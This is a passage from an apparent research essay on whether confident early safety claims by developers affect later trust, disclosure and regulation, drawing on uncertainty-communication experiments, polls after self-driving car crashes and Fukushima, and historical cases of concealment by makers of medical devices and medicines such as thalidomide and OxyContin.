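People may accept a range of numbers but dislike vague words, which would reconcile these findings. There is direct evidence for this. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics*, a summary of experiments by researchers at Otago, Cambridge and elsewhere, reports that people trusted the source of a statistic less if it said only that the true number could be higher or lower. Trust in the source did not fall when it expressed the uncertainty in numbers, though people found the statistic itself slightly less trustworthy.

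A review, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describes another study, in which participants in Spain read statements from the director of the health ministry about an imaginary flu outbreak and vaccine. They trusted the ministry less when the director used uncertain language, even if the message added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. Batteux and her colleagues, who found no immediate loss of trust in their own study, suspect that this earlier study found one because its wording was so uncertain. For example, participants read that the ministry was "not sure exactly how effective it will be".

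But vague words can't be the whole explanation. In the 2025 experiments on prior beliefs, Dries and colleagues expressed uncertainty only in words and always gave a reason for it. Across all participants, trust in the source did not clearly change in the first experiment and rose slightly in the second. Numbers don't always help, either. The same review describes an experiment on the side effects of an acne medicine, in which people found the messenger less credible when it gave a range than when it gave a single figure. When the range was narrow, a drug company still lost credibility but a local clinician did not. This suggests that the speakers with the strongest commercial motive to overstate safety may also get the least credit for being careful.

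The other possible explanation is that the effect of expressing doubt depends on whether the doubt fits the evidence. That would explain why doubt about whether vaccines cause autism did harm, while doubt about a new vaccine mostly did not. To test this, researchers would need to express doubt in the same words about a settled question and an open one, which none of these experiments did.

The experiments by Dries and her colleagues are still informative, because participants brought their own views of what was settled. The researchers asked 601 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were, then showed them a statement that the vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis. A second experiment, with 1,001 people, did the same for hurricanes and extreme weather. When the statement admitted no uncertainty, people trusted the source more the better the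 statement agreed with what they already believed. The standardised slopes were 0.53 and 0.46, meaning that a one-unit rise in agreement (one standard deviation) went with about half a unit more trust. Admitting uncertainty reduced the slope by 0.26 in the first experiment and by 0.41 in the second, leaving

0.53 − 0.26 = 0.27 and 0.46 − 0.41 = 0.05.

In the second experiment, trust hardly depended on prior beliefs when the source admitted uncertainty. People trusted the cautious source more than the confident one if the evidence contradicted their views, and less if the evidence confirmed them.

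One of the four versions in the vaccine experiment was the safety claim that there was no link with Bell's palsy. Adding uncertainty to this claim raised trust in its source among people who doubted vaccines. Among people who thought vaccines were safe, it lowered trust in the information but not in the source. A developer speaking to sceptics therefore has a reason to admit uncertainty from the start. One speaking mostly to enthusiasts, such as early buyers or investors, has less reason to do so and may hear complaints that it is underselling its product. This could partly explain why confident claims are so common at launches, although nobody in these experiments was a customer.

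Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from when the researchers stopped measuring. The Amsterdam and CDC experiments measured reactions to a single message, so they could detect only the immediate drawbacks of caution. Batteux, Dries and Stedtnitz and their colleagues continued until after the bad news, when earlier caution could help. Both kinds of result can be true of the same company, which might lose sales by being cautious in January but keep more of its reputation when the product fails in June.

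Before any failure, admitting uncertainty seems to have almost no effect on trust, on average. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 experiments and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 found no effect in either direction, and the overall result was the same for the seven experiments without major flaws. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) divided 43 articles by type of uncertainty. Admitting gaps in knowledge made the message very slightly more credible (d = 0.09), while uncertainty that came from disagreement among experts had a very small negative effect (d = −0.12). Developers who avoid caveats for fear of looking incompetent are probably worrying needlessly, though caveats may still reduce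 sales.

### Advisers whose confidence is checked

Psychologists had studied the same question with individual speakers long before the pandemic. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues gave people testimony from witnesses in a legal case. People initially found confident witnesses more believable. But when a witness turned out to be wrong about something, the error hurt their credibility more if they had been confident about it, and a less confident witness could end up more credible. The researchers concluded that listeners judge a speaker's calibration as well as the speaker's record. This result fits the Bayesian account of the trust effect, though confidence initially increased credibility here, unlike in the vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues.

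In *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013), Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun studied advisers who varied in confidence and accuracy. When participants could see how accurate the advice had been, they gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings. When that feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in paying to see an adviser's track record if the adviser sounded confident.

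The last result should worry regulators more than the first should reassure them. Overclaiming can reduce trust only after someone discovers it, and confident speakers seem to make their listeners less curious. Checking a carmaker's claim that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do may take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Until then, the claim resembles advice given without feedback. It is a guess that officials behave like laboratory participants, and an agency whose job is to check claims should be harder to lull. But an agency choosing which of several products to investigate might well start with the one whose maker sounds least sure.

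How a speaker conveys confidence also affects whether it can be held against them later. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney and another group of colleagues asked participants to judge possible collaborators or advisers, then told them how well those people had really performed. Overconfident people made the better impression at first. After the results were revealed, those who had expressed their confidence in words fell behind the cautious ones, but those who had shown it through their manner, which is easier to disown, stayed ahead.

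### Names that make promises

Product names may similarly let companies suggest what a product can do without making a claim that anyone could check. "Autopilot", for example, can suggest that a car drives itself. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems then on sale, all of which required the driver to stay attentive. The institute told people the systems' names but not their makers. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "ProPilot Assist".

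Autopilot was also by far the most famous of the five. Some respondents must have known it was Tesla's, and may have been thinking of news stories or videos of drivers with their hands off the wheel. The survey therefore measures the combined effect of the name and its reputation.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity linked to the American motoring association, avoided this problem in 2020 by inventing names. It introduced 90 people to the same partly automated driving system, calling it "AutonoDrive" for some and "DriveAssist" for others. The AutonoDrive group overestimated the system's abilities more than the DriveAssist group did. However, the groups also received different briefings, one stressing the system's abilities and the other its limits, so the name was only part of the difference. Together, the two studies make it likely that a company's choice of words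 changes what drivers expect, but neither isolates the effect of the name. California made a similar argument about wording in its legal case against Tesla's marketing.

These studies concern a harm that the vaccine experiments leave out. An inflated safety claim about a vaccine may disappoint people, but it does not make the vaccine more dangerous. A driver who believes a claim that the car can handle the road may stop watching it, which can help cause the kind of accident that proves the claim wrong. This also makes the effect on trust harder to measure later, because products with bold names could have more accidents as well as angrier customers.

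### Apology, denial and the temptation to stay silent

Developers have to say something after a failure, and *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin, Cecily Cooper and Kurt Dirks, 2004) tested whether apology or denial better repairs trust. Participants judged a job applicant, an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. In one version the accountant had not known the relevant rules, and in the other the accountant had broken them on purpose. Apologising repaired trust better when the accusation was incompetence, and denial worked better when it was dishonesty. An apology can suggest that someone will learn from a mistake, but after an accusation of dishonesty it confirms that the person is a liar. Even then, having apologised was the better choice if later evidence showed that the accountant was guilty.

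This is the closest the experiments come to the disclosure effect, and the connection requires an extra inference. When a product fails after its maker has called it safe, the public can conclude either that the maker did not know or that it lied. People are presumably more likely to conclude that it lied if the assurance was flat than if it was hedged. If so, a company that made a flat assurance has more to gain from denial, at least while it expects the evidence to stay hidden. A company that said "we think so, but we have only followed people for a few weeks" can apologise for a mistake it had warned was possible.

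There is some evidence against the middle step. In a follow-up survey in early 2023, Stedtnitz and her colleagues asked people why they thought the manufacturer had revised its figures. Fewer than one in ten chose the answer that it had exaggerated to sell more vaccines, both in the group shown safety figures and in the group shown effectiveness figures. But in that story the manufacturer had corrected itself after a few months, without a leak or a lawsuit, and a company tempted by denial would not do that.

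### From questionnaires to companies

None of the experiments described here used an AI company as the speaker, and most of the two-stage evidence concerns officials. The effects could be stronger or weaker for an AI company. Participants in the study by Batteux and colleagues already had little faith in their government's handling of the pandemic, averaging 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers suggest that people might take uncertainty as honesty in a politician and as incompetence in a doctor. People might interpret a software company's uncertainty either way, but the acne experiment is a reason to expect them to take it as incompetence.

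The delays are also unrealistic. Batteux and her colleagues told participants that a week had passed when only moments had, whereas a car or a drug may take years to show its faults. By then many people will have forgotten what the company promised, which would weaken the trust effect. Batteux and her colleagues point out that news coverage can draw attention to the contradiction again. The size of the effect outside the laboratory may therefore depend on whether the company said something quotable and a journalist remembers it. Real developers also make many announcements about a product, some of which turn out well, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how repeatedly admitting uncertainty affects trust over time.

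People who lose trust do not necessarily change their behavior, either. In an earlier experiment on financial forecasts by Batteux and two colleagues, investors thought less of forecasters who had given over-precise predictions but did not withdraw their money. If customers behave the same way, a developer could lose the public's trust and keep selling, and legislators would have to decide for themselves whether the loss of trust called for new rules.

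Participants in all of these experiments were the audience for an announcement. To test the disclosure effect, a researcher would need participants to act as the company. They could vouch publicly for a product in either confident or cautious words, assigned at random, and then receive an ambiguous defect report. The researcher would compare how often each group passed the report on. To test the regulatory effect, the participants would be officials who read either a confident or a cautious assurance and then decide whether to require another trial. Both experiments would also be artificial, but they would at least measure decisions about reporting or regulation rather than opinions about a stranger.

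## Opinion surveys and natural experiments after failures

Batteux and her colleagues measured the loss of trust immediately after the bad news. Polls that repeat a question for years can show how far opinion moves after a real failure and how long the change lasts. Explaining the change is harder, because neither accidents nor the promises that came before them are randomly assigned.

### Fear of self-driving cars

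On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motor clubs, had polled Americans about self-driving cars in December 2017 and polled them again a few weeks after the crash. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share of drivers afraid to ride in one rose from 63% to 73% between the two polls.

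AAA interviewed 1,004 adults for the first of these polls and, according to Hawkins, in *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, 1,014 for the second. For simple random samples of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the change, as a proportion, is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37/1004 + 0.73 × 0.27/1014) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.04.

The true interval is a little wider because the percentages cover only drivers, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the rise. The rise looks less dramatic in the longer series.

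| AAA poll | Drivers afraid to ride | Adults interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% | – |
| January 2017 | 78% | 1,012 |
| December 2017 | 63% | 1,004 |
| April 2018 | 73% | 1,014 |
| January 2019 | 71% | 1,008 |
| January 2020 (new method) | 60%, by subtraction | 1,301 |
| 2022 | 55% | – |
| January 2023 | 68% | – |
| Early 2024 | 66% | – |
| January 2025 | about 60% | 1,095 |

In 2016, before any self-driving test car had killed anyone, three in four U.S. drivers were already afraid of self-driving cars (Automotive Fleet, *75% of U.S. Drivers Fear Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). The Uber crash therefore seems to have undone a recent improvement, not pushed fear to a new high. Fear had fallen 15 points during 2017 (Fortune, 2018), more than it rose after the crash, and no single event obviously explains the fall. The Uber crash was also not the only bad news that March, when a Tesla driver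 died in another crash (Insurance Journal, 2018).

The published wording is also inconsistent. AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) described the 63% as "too afraid" to ride, while Fortune described the same 63% as "feeling afraid" to ride, which might include people who would ride anyway.

Fear had hardly fallen ten months after the crash, when AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019) put the share who were afraid at 71%. AAA then switched from phone interviews to a mostly online panel, and its *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes the results as "not directly comparable" with earlier ones. Between April 2018 and January 2020, the share who would trust a self-driving car fell from 20% to 12%, and the share who were afraid also appears to have fallen. The share who were unsure grew from 7% to 28%, perhaps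 because people find it easier to choose "unsure" on a screen than to say it to an interviewer. The series therefore can't show whether or when the effect of the Uber crash wore off.

Fear did not visibly rise after a later accident, in October 2023, when a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. It had already jumped from 55% to 68% by January 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, and was 66% in the first poll after the accident, according to CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024). The victim survived, and AAA polled people months after the accident instead of weeks, so the poll could have missed a brief reaction. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that by January 2025 six in ten people were afraid and 13% were willing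 to trust the car, up from 9% a year earlier.

*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2026) reports on a separate survey series that has used the same questions since 2019. Each year, the survey asked about 2,000 drivers how far they would trust each level of automation "to reduce the likelihood of a crash happening". Trust in self-driving cars fell over the period, as did comfort with robotaxis. The foundation suspects that news coverage of robotaxi mishaps is partly responsible, but it did not test this. Trust in systems that steer and brake while the driver stays in charge rose, although this category includes Tesla's Autopilot.

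Direct experience may affect trust as much as news does. In a survey of 8,567 American adults in early 2026, UT Austin found that people who had ridden in a driverless car were about three times as likely to think AI-powered transport more reliable. People who already trust the technology are also more likely to ride, so the ride itself probably explains only part of this difference. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to the technology.

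AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so if the Uber crash did cause the rise in 2018, every developer lost some goodwill, including any that had been careful in their public statements. The polls do not show whether Uber lost more than its competitors, because AAA did not ask about companies by name.

### Japanese opinion after Fukushima

The meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 were a far larger failure, and they followed years of official assurances that public inquiries later criticised. Since 2013, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun has asked Japanese people whether they favour restarting the country's idled reactors. These polls can show how long support took to recover, but not how far it first fell, because they have no baseline from before the accident, when the question would have made little sense.

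| Poll | For restarts | Against | Undecided or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asahi, 2013 | 28% | – | – |
| Nikkei, September 2021 | 44% | – | – |
| Nikkei, March 2022 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Jiji, July 2022 | 48.4% | 27.9% | 23.8% |
| Asahi, February 2023 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| Jiji, December 2025 | 44.7% | 26.1% | 29.2% |
| Asahi, February 2026 | 51% | 35% | 14% |

In Asahi's polls, support for restarting Japan's reactors took twelve years to reach a majority. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that it did so in February 2023, when 51% of 1,181 randomly selected people interviewed by phone were in favor. Support was also 51% three years later, but opposition had fallen by seven points, according to NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

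Other pollsters got different results. In a poll a year earlier by the business newspaper Nikkei, a majority wanted reactors to restart "if safety can be ensured" (The Japan Times, 2022). Respondents could agree with this without believing that the reactors are safe. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports slightly lower support than in 2022, with more than a quarter of people expressing no view.

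None of these polls asked about trust in the operator or the regulator, so the recovery doesn't show that the trust effect has faded. Someone can want a reactor switched on because heating is expensive while still distrusting the company that runs it. World Nuclear News attributes the recovery partly to energy costs after Russia invaded Ukraine, and National Herald's *Japan slowly returns to nuclear power 15 years after Fukushima disaster* adds worries about oil from the Middle East and the electricity that data centres will need.

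### Trust in AI companies

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. In *Americans and AI 2026*, they report that 59% had little or no confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly", the same share as in 2024.

The total stayed the same because opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats roughly cancelled out. The share without confidence fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Between the two surveys, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. Both groups could read about the same AI failures, so the failures alone can hardly explain why they moved in opposite directions, and party loyalty is the more likely cause.

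Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a small decline over a shorter period. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%. Over the same year, the share of that age group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Fear for their careers, rather than a broken safety promise, may therefore explain why young people lost trust.

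Both questions also group companies that build AI with companies that use it, so a bank with a chatbot counts as much as OpenAI. The Axios Harris Poll 100 does name developers, but it ranks well-known firms by reputation, which covers much more than safety. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, while Anthropic ranked 15th overall.

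### Separating the promise from the accident

To separate the effect of a promise from that of the accident itself, a researcher needs people who learned of the same accident but had heard different promises. The effect of the promise is then

(change among those who heard a confident promise) − (change among those who heard a cautious one).

Suppose a carmaker advertises its cars as "safer than any human driver" in some cities and uses a more guarded message in others, and one of its cars then kills someone. If fear rises by 12 points in the cities that saw the bold claim and by 8 in the others, the bold claim accounts for 4 of the 12 points, and the accident and other news account for the remaining 8. This holds only if fear would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups of cities, which would not be the case if the company advertised most boldly where people already loved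 its cars.

Unlike the polls on cars, reactors and AI, the vaccine experiments separate people by what they had previously heard. If Batteux and her colleagues' result carried over to real accidents, more than half of the 10-point rise after the Uber crash would have been unrelated to promises, but that is extrapolation from a questionnaire about an imaginary vaccine.

### The hidden database of medical-device failures

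Economists call this kind of comparison difference-in-differences. Cunningham and Kao (2025), in *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation*, applied it to a real event, though one about disclosure rather than trust. In June 2019 the FDA published six million reports of problems with medical devices, most of which doctors and patients had never been able to see.

Device makers in the United States must normally tell the FDA about a death, serious injury or malfunction within 30 days of learning of it, and the report goes into a public database called MAUDE. In 1999, to save paperwork, the FDA began a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting, which let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. The summaries did not fit MAUDE's format, and the FDA did not publish them anywhere else. The programme started with 12 types of device, including breast implants and mechanical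 heart valves, and grew to cover 102. Reports of deaths were rarer in the programme than in MAUDE, but serious injuries made up a larger share of its reports.

Few outsiders knew about the FDA's programme of hidden reports. Even Robert Califf, a former deputy commissioner of the agency, was unaware of it. Sales representatives could leave the hidden reports out when describing a device's safety. Kaiser Health News, a medical news service, revealed the programme in March 2019, and the FDA closed it three months later.

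The theory of unravelling, in which buyers assume the worst about a silent seller, does not account for this. A surgeon who looked up a stapler in MAUDE and found few complaints had no reason to suspect that there were more in another database, so the low count looked like a good record.

Cunningham and Kao followed 5,180 types of device from 2003 to 2023. They compared those with at least one hidden report to those with none, before and after the release, and counted applications to sell new devices. Their regression used the logarithm of applications and gave a coefficient of −0.207, which they convert into a percentage:

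e^(−0.207) − 1 ≈ −0.19.

Applications for the exposed types thus fell by about 19% relative to the others. The percentage is only approximate because most types had no applications in a typical year, and zero has no logarithm. Keeping those years in the regression requires an adjustment, such as adding one to every count, which makes the conversion to a percentage inexact. The decline still appeared in several checks, including one that excluded products and companies involved in the response to Covid-19.

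The FDA had started winding the programme down in 2017, two years before it released the data, which let Cunningham and Kao separate two explanations. Applications should have dropped from 2017 if companies mainly minded losing the ability to hide their own problems, and in 2019 if they mainly reacted to learning about other companies' problems. Most of the drop came in 2019, in response to rivals' reports. Companies with hidden reports of their own also seemed to cut back from 2017, but that result is only borderline statistically significant.

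Withholding had therefore hidden the failures from competitors as well as customers. Once companies could see each other's failures, many seem to have decided that certain kinds of device were riskier than they had thought. Applications also fell by about 20% for device types that were not in the hidden database but were technologically related to types that were. News of one company's failures can thus slow development across a field, including at firms that hid nothing.

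Other failures affect rivals differently. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) found that lawsuits over devices were followed by fewer new products from both the companies sued and others, though they describe the decline in their research brief as temporary and limited to the type of product in dispute. After a recall, by contrast, competitors tend to speed up, according to Harvard's Ariel Stern, quoted in Jama Software's *Preventing Medical Device Recalls More Critical Than Previously Thought*. This is plausibly because a recall points to one company's mistake, while six million reports can reveal a weakness in the technology itself.

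Firms that had sold devices in the programme's markets moved their development work away from those devices and related ones, but their work on other devices did not clearly decline. The remaining firms, many of them newcomers, applied to sell more novel devices in the exposed markets, and a larger share of their patents concerned safety. That is encouraging, but patents are a rough guide to safety, and Cunningham and Kao did not measure whether fewer patients were harmed.

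The established firms became less likely to base new devices on novel technology. Cunningham and Kao suggest that secrecy had encouraged them to take such risks, since complaints about a new design would not reach the public. The study provides evidence of what firms do when they can withhold bad news, but not of whether an early safety claim makes them want to, because it does not include how each company had advertised its devices. Now that the database is public, a researcher could add that information and check whether the companies that made the boldest claims had also sent the largest share of their reports to the database while it was hidden.

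## Archives and court records on medicines

Cunningham and Kao could count the failures that device makers had hidden, but could not compare them with what the makers had promised. Lawsuits over medicines can make that comparison possible, because courts force companies to hand over internal letters that historians can check against the advertisements. These records are biased because lawyers pick out the documents that help their side. Elixir Sulfanilamide, thalidomide and OxyContin are also all famous failures, so they may not represent medicines in general. But the letters are dated, so historians can use them to tell whether the safety claim or the secrecy came first.

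### A poisonous medicine with no safety promise

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that doctors already gave as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting solvent related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was poisonous, and no American law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children.

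Massengill had made no bold claim about the elixir's safety. It had only implied, as the seller of any medicine does, that the product would not kill the patient. The only false statement the FDA could act on was the name. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none, so inspectors could seize it as misbranded. If the company had called it a "solution", inspectors would have had no legal ground to seize it.

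The company was evasive even though it had made no safety promise to protect. Its first telegrams to druggists, doctors and salesmen asked for the product back without mentioning that it was deadly, and it sent clearer ones only when the FDA insisted. Its owner, Samuel Massengill, expressed regret for the deaths but denied any manufacturing error or responsibility. This is a single case, but it is a reason not to treat evasiveness after a disaster as a sign of the disclosure effect.

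New safety rules can also arise without a broken promise. Congress had been debating a new food and drug law since 1933, and it added the requirement to show that new drugs were safe after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

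### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a non-prescription sedative called Contergan. Sleeping pills of the time could easily kill in an overdose, but Grünenthal's researchers had failed to find a dose of thalidomide that killed laboratory mice. The company advertised the drug as non-toxic and completely safe. The mouse tests were evidence only that a single large dose was unlikely to be fatal. They provided no evidence about the effects of months of use or the effects on a fetus.

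In 1958 Grünenthal wrote to tens of thousands of German doctors recommending thalidomide for pregnant and nursing women, relying on a doctor's report that covered only nursing mothers. Distillers, the British licensee, told doctors that its version could be given "with complete safety" to both groups. In the United States, the William S. Merrell Company told its salesmen in 1960 that the drug's safety was firmly established. Merrell did not yet have approval to sell the drug and was giving it to doctors for what were officially trials.

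By 1959 doctors were writing to Grünenthal about patients with numb, tingling or painful hands and feet. When the neurologist Ralf Voss asked that October whether the drug could damage nerves, the company replied that it knew of no such effect. Hundreds of reports followed. Grünenthal added a mild warning to its leaflet in late 1960, but did not apply to make the drug prescription-only until May 1961. Internal papers that prosecutors later collected show that managers worried about losing over-the-counter sales, but they would have had that motive regardless of what their advertisements said.

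The company acted much faster on birth defects. In mid-November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz told Grünenthal that he suspected the drug was causing severe limb malformations. The company disputed his evidence but withdrew the drug within two weeks, after a newspaper had published his suspicion. Estimates of the number of children born with thalidomide injuries usually start at around 10,000. The same early promise preceded a delay of about two years over nerve damage and a delay of less than two weeks over birth defects, so the promise can't account for the difference in speed. The difference probably came from the severity of the harm and the newspaper story.

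Nine Grünenthal managers and scientists went on trial in 1968. After the company agreed to pay 100 million marks to the affected children, the court ended the case in December 1970 without a verdict, so no judge ruled on what the defendants had known and hidden.

Merrell applied for American approval of thalidomide in September 1960, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She found the evidence inadequate, more like testimonials than studies, and each time she asked for more, the 60-day review period under the 1938 law restarted. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage. She told Merrell that it had known of such reports and had not been frank with her, and asked for proof that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Merrell repeatedly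 lobbied her and her superiors, then withdrew its application in March 1962.

In experiments by Sah and her colleagues, people were less interested in checking an adviser who sounded confident. Merrell's confidence, however, seems to have made Kelsey more curious. The 1938 law also gave her the power to keep the drug off the market. A West German official who shared her doubts in 1957 would have had no comparable power.

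The refusal helped to pass another law, although Congress had been discussing drug reform since Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the industry in December 1959. Kefauver was mainly interested in high prices, and his bill was losing its strongest provisions when the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962. The amendments Congress passed that October required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that new drugs worked, and ended approval by default after 60 days. The FDA has also regulated prescription drug advertising since that year, as John Jenkins (2002), then director of its Office of New Drugs, told the Senate.

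Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the American requirement to prove effectiveness did not address the problem that had caused the scandal. It was included because reformers already wanted it. West Germany, where Grünenthal had promoted the drug hardest and where most of the injured children lived, did not pass a law requiring full proof of safety and effectiveness before sale until 1976. If bold claims led to strict rules once they failed, West Germany should have acted first. The simpler explanation for the order is that the United States already had an established regulator and a pending bill, although one could argue instead that the claims delayed German rules.

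### One sentence on the OxyContin label

In 1996, Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin, a tablet that releases the opioid painkiller oxycodone over about 12 hours. The tablet's FDA-approved label included the statement that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", meaning its potential for misuse. Purdue had no clinical studies showing that OxyContin was less addictive or less open to abuse than other painkillers. It admitted this in the *Agreed Statement of Facts* (2007), which its affiliate Purdue Frederick signed as part of a guilty plea in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia.

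The sentence had some scientific support. Purdue Pharma (2017) listed six papers in its defence, including an experiment in which slow-release alprazolam, a sedative, had less abuse potential than the ordinary version. But all six appeared before OxyContin went on sale, and the theory applies to tablets swallowed whole. Crushing a tablet releases the dose at once. According to the agreed statement, Purdue's own study found that someone could get about 68% of the oxycodone from a 10 mg tablet into a syringe by crushing the tablet and stirring it in water.

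The word "believed" makes the sentence hard to call false, but it is still a premature safety claim because it credits OxyContin with an advantage that nobody had tested in OxyContin. The FDA's medical reviewers had been stricter. One wrote in October 1995, "I would not allow a 'better' claim," and another advised limiting "competitive promotion" because the drug's only proven advantage was that patients took it less often.

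Who wrote the sentence remains in dispute. Purdue Pharma says that the FDA suggested it and asked for no studies to support it. Its main witness is Robert Reder, who handled the label for the company and testified that, as best he could recall, the agency added the sentence on its own initiative. Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2019), which draws on court files that had been under seal in West Virginia, gives reasons for doubt:

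- A draft label from December 1994 did not contain the sentence.
- In early 1995 Purdue commissioned focus groups with about 40 doctors. Some named abuse potential as the drug's biggest drawback, and the resulting report advised that evidence of lower abuse could greatly increase sales.
- In August 1995 the sentence appeared among the tracked changes in a draft that Purdue sent back to the FDA.

Reder acknowledged in another deposition that he had typed the words "delayed absorption" into a draft, but thought he had done so while on the phone with the FDA. Curtis Wright, who led the agency's review, could not remember who wrote the sentence. Wright took a job at Purdue two years after leaving the FDA. Purdue denies that the focus groups had any influence.

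The sentence's earlier wording may matter more than who wrote it. A lawyer questioning Reder said it had replaced one admitting that Purdue had not studied the tablet's abuse liability. Reder did not dispute this, and defended the new sentence as a general statement that made sense at the time. If the lawyer was right, an admission of ignorance became a reassurance without any new evidence.

The FDA agreed with the claim, whoever wrote it. Jenkins testified that the agency had expected less abuse because a slowly absorbed drug gives no sudden "rush" when taken properly. The agency also took reassurance from MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet that Purdue had sold for years without significant reports of abuse. Jenkins was explaining an error to senators, so he had a strong reason to make it sound sensible but less reason to invent the agency's part in it.

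### From "believed" to a sales pitch

Purdue told its sales representatives to use the sentence, and some of them left out its qualification. The company admitted in the agreed statement that they told doctors it meant OxyContin gave no "buzz", was less addictive than immediate-release opioids and could "weed out" addicts. A Tennessee doctor complained to Purdue about a representative who kept insisting that the drug was less addictive after he had challenged her. He said their last conversation turned into a "shouting match". She testified that it was not her practice to discuss addiction, Marketplace reports.

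Purdue dropped another claim from its printed materials but later taught it in sales training. In October 1995 the company sent the FDA draft launch materials with a promise of "fewer 'peaks and valleys'" in patients' blood than with immediate-release oxycodone. The agency suggested that any such comparison show both drugs on the graph, and Purdue said in January 1996 that it had deleted the statement. In December 1998 a pharmacist hired by the company taught its district sales managers the same point using a graph that did not show the clinical data. From 1999 Purdue let some new representatives draw their own graphs during training.

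The FDA could do little about this in advance. Jenkins explained that the agency generally reviewed promotional material only after a company had begun using it, and conversations in doctors' offices left no material to review. The agency could therefore approve careful wording for the label without controlling what doctors were told.

By March 2000, staff in several parts of Purdue had received reports of abuse from different communities. That November, the company amended the sentence to apply to OxyContin "when used properly for the management of pain" and told representatives to keep using it. Staw's theory would predict this, since people defending an earlier decision tend to adjust it before they abandon it, but a wish to keep selling the drug would also explain it.

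### Bad news inside Purdue

The best evidence on the disclosure effect concerns withdrawal symptoms rather than abuse. Purdue studied low-dose OxyContin in patients with osteoarthritis, some of whom stopped taking it for set periods.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 1999 | A British affiliate sends Purdue a list of eight patients in the study with possible withdrawal symptoms. It warns that pain returning might explain some of them, but advises that over-reporting is safer than under-reporting |
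| March 2000 | A journal article that Purdue staff helped to draft suggests that patients on less than 60 mg a day can stop without tapering the dose |
| May 2000 | Purdue's medical services department reports at least three calls in two days about patients unable to stop without withdrawal symptoms |
| June 2000 | Purdue sends the article to its whole sales force, with a marketing tip repeating the point |
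| February 2001 | A review of the data finds eleven patients with possible withdrawal symptoms |
| February to June 2001 | Purdue distributes another 10,615 copies of the article to sales representatives |

In March 2001 an employee asked a supervisor whether the withdrawal data were worth writing up, or whether doing so would "add to the current negative press and should be deferred". The supervisor replied that he or she would not write it up "at this point", and nobody wrote up the data.

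This is strong evidence of concealment, but weaker evidence that an early safety claim caused it. The case passes the hoop test, because representatives had been telling doctors since the launch that OxyContin was less likely to cause withdrawal. However, the reason given in the email is bad publicity, which a company whose label made modest claims would also have feared. Purdue also had the British warning a year before the article appeared, so the article cannot be why the company ignored it.

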